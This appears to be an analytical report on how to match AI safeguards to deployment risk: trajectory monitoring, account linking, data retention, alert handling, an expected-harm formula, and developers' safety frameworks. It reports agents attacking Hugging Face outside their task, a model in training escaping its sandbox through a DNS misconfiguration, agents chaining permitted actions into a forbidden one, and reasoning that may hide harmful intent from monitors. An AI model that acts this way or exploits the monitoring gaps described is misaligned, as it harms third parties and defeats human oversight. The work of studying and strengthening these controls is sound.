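Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it found through automated safeguards and human investigation and banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only bans with enough detail for analysis, and because every account in it was caught, it can't be used to estimate what share of malicious accounts escape detection. Some cases are also found without an automated alert, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public information among its sources of leads.

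### Trajectory monitoring

Agents can cause the same problem without a malicious user. Suppose a travel company asks an agent to compare hotel prices and tells it not to contact any hotels. The agent looks up a hotel's address, drafts an email asking for a discount, saves the draft in a shared folder, and starts a program that sends everything in that folder. The company allows its agents to take each of these actions, but together the actions result in an email to a hotel, which the company had forbidden.

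OpenAI argues that controls on single actions are no longer enough for models that work alone for hours, days or even weeks. A monitor has to check whether each action is allowed and also what result the whole sequence of actions is leading to. It also needs the user's original instructions. For example, an email to a hotel breaks a rule only if the user asked the agent not to contact hotels.

Checking a whole trajectory takes more computing power than checking its steps separately. If a monitor rereads everything after each of 1,000 steps, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 steps, or 500,500. If it checks once every 50 steps, it processes only 10,500, but the agent can take dozens of steps before the next check. Reusing earlier calculations can save some of this work. An operator could also run extra checks before actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

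Automated monitoring takes significant compute, even for large developers. According to the blog thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a journalist in August 2026 that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model lets the user decide whether a paused run should continue. This suits an honest employee whose agent has gone wrong, but a malicious customer would tell the agent to carry on. An external provider therefore also has to send serious alerts to its own staff.

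An employer can often give the monitor better evidence than an outside provider can, because the employer controls the machines on which the agent acts. It can compare the agent's account of its work with records of files and network connections. A provider whose customer runs the agent elsewhere usually receives only the model's proposed actions and whatever results the customer's software sends back.

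OpenAI has published no true-positive or false-positive rates for its monitor. Trajectory monitoring seems necessary for long-running agents, but there is much less public evidence about how well it works than for classifiers that block answers.

### Harmful work split across accounts

Monitoring accounts one at a time won't reveal a project that someone has spread over many of them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same weakness in classifiers that judge one text at a time. Providers respond by linking accounts, as Anthropic did with the fraudulent accounts used to copy its models. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic also began developing new ways to investigate hacking campaigns spread across many accounts.

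Linking requests works best when a project needs many of them, because each one adds evidence. It helps much less when someone sends a few questions from two unconnected accounts. In those cases, the provider depends on blocking each dangerous answer and on verifying users before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities. Linking also requires records of many innocent customers' activity, and some customers don't allow the provider to keep any.

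### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Under an arrangement called zero data retention, a provider doesn't store a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. A hospital or a bank may want this because nobody can steal or misuse records the provider doesn't keep. The provider can still block answers during generation, since it has the text then. But it can't reread a suspicious conversation later or search the text of old requests for patterns.

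In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that made zero retention unavailable for both models. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, advice to businesses from the research firm Forrester, warned that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. InfoQ (2026) pointed to teams that had chosen Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, specifically for its privacy protections.

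Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in less than three months. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that it did so after businesses objected. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring its most advanced models without keeping customers' requests and answers.

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that businesses would get it from autumn 2026, and quotes a claim that it gives them the same privacy as zero retention. An honest customer whose key is stolen has good reason to help investigators read the records, but evidence on a customer's own systems is much less dependable when that customer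 is the suspect.

A provider could also delete the text and keep only the classifier's scores. It could still see a steady rise in one account's scores, but an investigator couldn't read the requests to tell whether they came from a penetration tester or a criminal.

Even keeping records for 30 days can leave little time for an investigation. If investigators had started at the end of the three weeks in which the criminal used the stolen AI key, a 30-day rule would have given them about ten days before the earliest records began to be deleted. For comparison, Anthropic took ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign.

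### Privacy and false alarms

Most people whose conversations a monitor flags have done nothing wrong. On the illustrative service, the first classifier flags about 10,000 harmless requests a day. The second classifier cuts these to 100 before anyone reads them, so it protects privacy as well as saving reviewers' time.

A false alarm can also keep a harmless conversation in storage for years. If Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's conversation as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to business products, where Anthropic normally removes deleted conversations from its storage within 30 days. If the illustrative service kept all its remaining false alarms for two years, it would eventually hold about 73,000 harmless conversations. It could avoid storing most of them for that long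 by deleting each conversation as soon as a reviewer cleared it.

Employees have less choice about being monitored than customers, who can move to another provider. An employee who asks the company's model how to word a complaint about her manager may reasonably worry about who will read the conversation. An employer can reduce this worry by having the security team, not line managers, review alarms, and by using the records only to investigate misuse. These limits probably also help security, because staff who distrust the monitoring may turn to personal accounts that the company can't monitor.

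### Reasoning that a monitor can't rely on

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a monitor may be able to find a harmful plan before the model carries it out. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model goes on to do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that more sophisticated models may learn to hide harmful intent behind harmless-looking reasoning.

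Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful to monitors. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training of this kind would make the reasoning less useful, and aims to avoid such training.

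Besides network records, a monitor can use probes, which may detect a problem in the model's activations when the text looks harmless. Probes can fail on cases unlike their training data. Written reasoning is still worth monitoring, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote openly that the target was outside their task. But a lack of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that an agent is behaving well.

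### Alerts that nobody acts on

A correct alert prevents nothing if nobody responds, as OpenAI found when its staff let a test continue after a security alert in June 2026. Sometimes staff don't respond because they lack time. Investigating 30 alerts a day at 20 minutes each takes ten hours. One person working eight hours a day would be ten hours behind by the end of a five-day week, and a serious alert might be waiting in the queue.

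The operator can add reviewers, raise the alert threshold or have software put the most serious alerts first. It should also decide in advance who may stop the work and what happens if that person is asleep. For an agent with access to important systems, the safer default is to pause it automatically until someone has investigated. Twenty false alarms a day would then interrupt 20 tasks, but most of those tasks can resume the next morning, while an agent left running overnight in another company's network may do damage that nobody can reverse.

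## Matching controls to the deployment and its risk

Every control adds expense, delay or a loss of privacy, so few operators can use all of them at full strength. To choose a proportionate set, an operator has to estimate how much harm a deployment would cause without a given control, and how much of that harm the control would prevent.

### A formula for expected harm

Expected harm is the average daily loss if a deployment ran unchanged for a very long time. Some of it comes from people who misuse the model, and the rest from harmful actions the model takes unasked:

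expected harm = (N × a × p × u × L) + (T × q × v × M)

In the part for misuse, N is the number of requests a day and a is the share of them that are harmful attempts. p is the chance that an attempt would succeed if nothing interfered, u is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the safeguards fail to stop, and L is the average loss from each success.

In the part for unasked actions, T is the number of tasks agents carry out each day, and q is the chance that a task leads to a harmful action nobody requested. v is the share of these actions that the safeguards fail to stop, and M is the average loss from each one.

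Vetting users lowers a, usage limits cap N, and classifiers lower u. Narrow permissions lower L and M by limiting the damage that anyone or anything can do after getting past the other controls. A short list of authorised users does not change q, but it may lower T because fewer people start agents.

### An illustrative comparison

The service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful attempts. A company whose staff send 20,000 requests a day would face far fewer. If the company has vetted its staff well enough that only one request in a million is a harmful attempt, a tenth of the external share, it faces 0.02 attempts a day, or one every 50 days.

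If everything else is equal, the external service has 5,000 times as many successful misuse attempts (100 ÷ 0.02). Expected harm is the same for both deployments only if an internal success does 5,000 times as much harm as an external one.

Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards, so internal attempts may be more likely to succeed. Suppose 10 per cent of external attempts succeed, compared with 90 per cent of attempts against an internal version without safeguards. If there are 5,000 external attempts for each internal one, total expected losses are equal when an internal success costs about 556 times as much as an external one (5,000 ÷ 9). For example, if external successes cost $1,000 each on average and total $10,000 a day, internal successes would cause the same daily loss at an average of about $556,000 each.

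Whether successful internal misuse could cost $556,000 depends on what the model can access. A misused meeting summary almost certainly couldn't cost that much, but if an employee used an unrestricted agent to steal a leading model's weights, the theft would probably cost far more.

Some losses, such as the damage from a biological weapon, are the same whether an employee or a customer asked for the instructions. The ratio of losses is then one, and the company's expected harm in this example is 1/556 of the external service's. Low traffic and careful vetting therefore justify lighter controls on some kinds of internal misuse, but they are a much weaker reason for light controls on a model with access to the company's most sensitive systems.

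An internal classifier can be good value even when total internal harm is much smaller than external harm, provided that the fixed costs of installing it and responding to its alerts aren't too high. Running it costs roughly the same per request as running an external one, and internal use accounts for only 1/500 of the requests. If both classifiers stop the same proportion of attempts, the internal one prevents as much harm per request once a successful internal attempt does ten times as much harm as an external one.

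This doesn't include harmful actions the model takes without being asked, which require no malicious employee. If the company's agents carry out 2,000 long tasks a day, one task in 100,000 leads to a harmful action, and safeguards stop half of these actions, one gets through every 100 days. That is similar to the rate of successful misuse of the unrestricted version, about once every 56 days. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Transformer reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had compared the danger to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

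### How far to trust the numbers

All these inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Providers can count the harmful attempts they notice but not the ones they miss. Tests of safeguards produce so few successful attacks that one more or fewer can greatly change the estimated success rate. Hardly anyone has data on how much damage a catastrophe caused by a language model would do.

These errors multiply, so if the estimates of the share of harmful attempts, the chance of success and the loss could each be off by a factor of ten, their product could be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The break-even figure of 5,000 could then be anything from 5 to 5 million. The attempts also aren't independent, because one person who finds a jailbreak can post it online, and a hundred others may use it the same day.

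An average can also make a catastrophe look affordable. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $100 billion averages $10 million a year, but a company that suffers the loss faces the full $100 billion. An operator therefore needs a separate limit on the worst outcome. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* emphasizes such outcomes, and its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

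The formula still helps identify which number matters most. If a company halves its list of authorised users but each of its agents can still delete the training cluster, it has reduced a but not M.

### When internal use triggers duties

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are built mainly on capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards or a closer analysis of the risk once a model can do something sufficiently dangerous. These three policies differ considerably in what they require before anyone outside the company can use the model.

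OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to deploy it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

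OpenAI applied the higher standard to Astra, a model that was then unreleased, before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule that level out. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter rules on isolation, network access and monitoring. Eleven days later, a significant number of those workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

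Below the Critical capability level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires fewer safeguards for internal use than for external deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, concludes that a High level in biology or chemistry requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. It adds that a High level in hacking "probably" also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour when OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

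OpenAI's stated practice now goes further than both documents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model advances to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and trains its frontier models without live internet access. In internal deployment, OpenAI explains, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, so the company relies more on the model's training, live monitoring and controls in the surrounding system. It monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases are narrower in scope, as the September version covered reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

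Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) comes closest to the common rule. If a model could help people build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others on a dangerous scale, the framework requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment but not for internal deployment. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. It still requires security for the weights at every stage, because someone who stole them could remove the model's safeguards.

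The framework does cover some internal use when the danger comes from the model itself. One threshold applies to models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that threshold, the company periodically assesses the risk, and it must find the remaining risk acceptable before any "high-risk internal deployment". If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. For models that reach the thresholds for automating AI research, it follows a stronger version of the same process, with a safety case.

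This division broadly fits the illustrative comparison, because vetting does much more to prevent employees from seeking weapons instructions than to prevent an agent from evading oversight. But relying on baseline controls, as Google DeepMind does, makes sense only if the group of insiders stays small and well vetted. That would be a poor assumption for a group like Anthropic's 50,000 contractors.

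For internal use, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) mainly requires the company to analyse risks and publish its analysis. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model whose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test. If Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed all those it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

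In the policy, Anthropic also recommends a demanding standard for insiders. Once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with the greatest possible access couldn't get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to account for internal tools that are less restricted than the products, and the restrictions would have to apply even to the chief executive. But Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of the policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

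OpenAI's recent practice is the clearest guide for a company deciding which controls to switch on for an internal agent. OpenAI's controls depend on whether the agent uses tools, while Google DeepMind's depend on whether the company classes the deployment as high-risk. Under its policy, Anthropic gives outsiders the fullest account of the reasoning, but usually after staff have started using the model.

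### RAND's two lists

These frameworks are for companies that build the most capable models. RAND's checklist also suits organisations that add someone else's model to their own systems, with separate lists for internal operations and external products.

Nineteen of the 23 internal controls also appear on the external list in the same or nearly the same words. Both lists include limits on requests, checks of inputs and outputs, restrictions on what the model can reach over the network, and logs that reveal tampering.

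Four controls appear only on the internal list: restricting the interface to authorised users, encrypting data in transit, continuously watching for unusual inputs and outputs, and automatically blocking suspicious traffic. The last two are forms of automated monitoring, which the common rule assigns to external deployments. Controls found only on the external list include a separate token for each application, a defined role for the model, and ordinary code that checks the format of answers.

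RAND's shorter guide selects five controls each for internal and external deployment. Three are on both lists: monitoring what passes through the interface, checking inputs, and protecting the network. The internal list omits restricting the interface to authorised users. An operator shouldn't treat a control's absence from one list as advice against using it, since RAND presumably doesn't mean that a public product can do without encryption.

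The lists help an operator notice a control it has forgotten, but they don't show how strict each control should be. A limit of 50 requests a minute and a limit of 4,000 would both satisfy the item on usage limits.

### Controls for five settings

The table below lists suggested starting points for five settings. Operators would need to adjust them to their model and the systems it can reach.

| Setting | Credentials | Network reach | Monitoring | Human review | Grounds for withdrawal |
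|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff summariser without tools | Ordinary individual staff login | None for the model | Usage log and an alert for unusual volume | The employee reads each summary before using it | The user leaves or changes role; the model gains tools |
| Unreleased coding agent | A short-lived credential for each agent, linked to the person who started it | Approved internal services only | Every action, judged as part of the whole task | A second person approves changes to training code, safeguards or access to weights | The agent tries to get round a block; its owner can't explain its actions |
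| Capability test with safeguards off | Named testers, with a credential that expires when the test ends | No internet, including through shared services | A monitor outside the test environment, plus network records | Approval before the test and a person on call who can stop it | Any unexpected connection or contact between isolated agents |
| Verified partner | A contract with the organisation, and an individual account and hardware key for each user | Only systems that the partner has permission to test | Classifiers for abilities the partner hasn't been granted, and a review of account patterns | Provider staff check unusual use and renew the approval | Use outside the approved purpose; a stolen credential the partner didn't report |
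| Open API sign-up | A key for each program, with spending and usage caps for the whole account | No access to the provider's internal systems | A classifier on every answer, and checks for linked accounts | People read the alarms that a second classifier keeps | Confirmed misuse, a fraudulent account or a leaked key |

The summariser needs the fewest controls because it can usually meet the conditions for relying on user limits alone. The organisation already has staff logins, so individual accounts cost almost nothing extra. Adding new tools is one of the grounds for withdrawal because the summariser would then no longer belong in this row.

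For the coding agent, the main danger comes from the tasks it runs and the systems it can change. Monitoring every action takes substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system used roughly 20 per cent as much as the model activity it monitored, although the figure varied widely between workloads. That overhead seems reasonable for an agent that can alter the next model's training, but high for one that renames files in a copied folder. Human approval should cover only the few changes that could do lasting damage, so that reviewers have time to read them.

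A capability test removes refusals or classifiers to raise the model's chance of success, so the operator has to compensate by restricting what the model can reach. A sandbox isn't enough by itself. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's models in training used a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, to reach the live internet from an isolated environment. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

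The person on call also needs a reliable way to stop the run. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of receiving the command. It works inside the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own way to stop a run. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

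A verified partner is unlikely to be malicious, but it can use model capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else, so someone who stole one of its accounts could do a lot of harm. The partner should set its own limits on which systems the model can reach, because the provider usually can't enforce them on the partner's network.

With open sign-up, providers see the most attempts at harmful use and have the weakest evidence of who is making them, so they rely mainly on blocking dangerous answers as the model produces them. If a customer's key leaks, that justifies revoking the key but not banning the customer, who may well be the victim.

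### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Critics of proportionality can point out that developers admit their estimates are rough. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. OpenAI calls its harmful manipulation tiers and most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also treats the abilities it finds in a one-time test as a minimum, because the same model may later be able to do more with better tools or prompts.

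The uncertainty rules out fine distinctions, such as giving one team a limit of 1,800 requests and another a limit of 2,000 on the basis of expected harm. But many decisions don't need much precision. Suppose a company thinks a successful attempt at internal misuse would do between 10,000 and a million times as much harm as a successful external attempt. Its highest estimate is a hundred times its lowest, but the whole range lies above the break-even figure of 556, so the company can conclude that internal misuse deserves at least as much attention as external misuse.

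When the range includes the break-even figure, the operator can apply the stricter control for a while and relax it if the evidence improves. OpenAI did this with Astra. Restricting a harmless model for a month has real drawbacks but is reversible, while restricting a dangerous model too little may not be. This reasoning can justify almost any restriction if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, so the operator should also write down what evidence would lead it to relax the control.

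### Classification that suits the developer

A company that classifies its own models has an interest in choosing a lower tier, and the frameworks give it considerable discretion to do so. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the new thresholds but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework generally doesn't state how confident the company must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

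Competition also tempts companies to accept more risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's own release adds little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. This may be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic's policy at least requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve a Risk Report when such a comparison is a major factor in a decision to go ahead.

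Developers sometimes choose a tier that is inconvenient for them. OpenAI's caution over Astra, for example, significantly set back its own research. However, OpenAI made that decision under unusual scrutiny, weeks after its agents had broken into another company, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would classify a model in ordinary circumstances.

Outside checks would help more than relying on a company's good intentions. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public report. Its trust can also request a review. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, any of whom can object, but they would be criticising their own employer.

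Operators can also leave less to judgement by basing rules on facts, such as whether a model uses tools, whether its classifiers are running and whether it has internet access. These are much easier to check than whether a model is "significantly" more dangerous than the last one. A developer could still hide the facts, but it would have to lie about them instead of stretching a definition.

### Why not use one strict baseline?

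A single strict standard would avoid most of these arguments, and OpenAI's experience is a good case for one. The company did not monitor the ExploitGym tests because it considered internal deployments and frontier training runs riskier. That approach was proportionate, but the company misjudged where the risk was. A rule requiring a monitor for every model with tools would have covered those tests without anyone having to predict the danger.

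A uniform standard works badly when it includes controls that defeat the purpose of the work or are expensive. A test of what a model can do without its classifiers can't run with the classifiers on. The housing association that summarises minutes would gain almost nothing from a security team on call at night. If the standard is strict enough for an unreleased hacking model, most other teams will ask for exemptions. Someone then has to decide which to grant, so the organisation is judging risk case by case again, but with less thought about how to do it.

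It is better to apply basic controls to nearly every deployment and vary the more demanding ones with risk. The basic controls are individual accounts, expiring permissions, a log that users can't edit and a named person who can switch the model off. Monitoring of actions should be automatic for any agent with access to important systems. The use of isolated networks, second approvals and round-the-clock reviewers can depend on the estimated harm. An operator that misclassifies a deployment still has the basic controls, so its mistake is less likely to go unnoticed for months.

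### Events that should prompt reassessment

An assessment describes a deployment on the day someone made it. The operator should repeat it after any of these events:

- The model changes, either through a new version or through further training of the old one.
- The model gains a tool, a permission or a network connection, or a service it uses gains one.
- Someone turns off a safeguard, or discovers that it hasn't been running.
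- A new group of users gets access, such as contractors or a partner's staff.
- Use grows sharply, or people start using the model for work that the assessment didn't cover.
- A tester, a monitor or an outside researcher finds a way past a control.
- An incident or a near miss occurs, including at another company with a similar set-up.
- The supplier changes its terms, for example by no longer keeping the records on which investigators would rely.

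Developers' frameworks include some conditions for revisiting a model's risk. OpenAI may update its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act after further training, riskier integrations or a serious incident. Google DeepMind repeats its assessment for a later version of a model if the new abilities could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Its rule applies to external deployment, so a company would have to remove that condition to use the rule for internal agents.

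Scheduling reassessments by date is also useful, because ten small changes may each seem too minor to prompt a new assessment. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception makes little sense for an internal agent that will keep its permissions after the new model is released.
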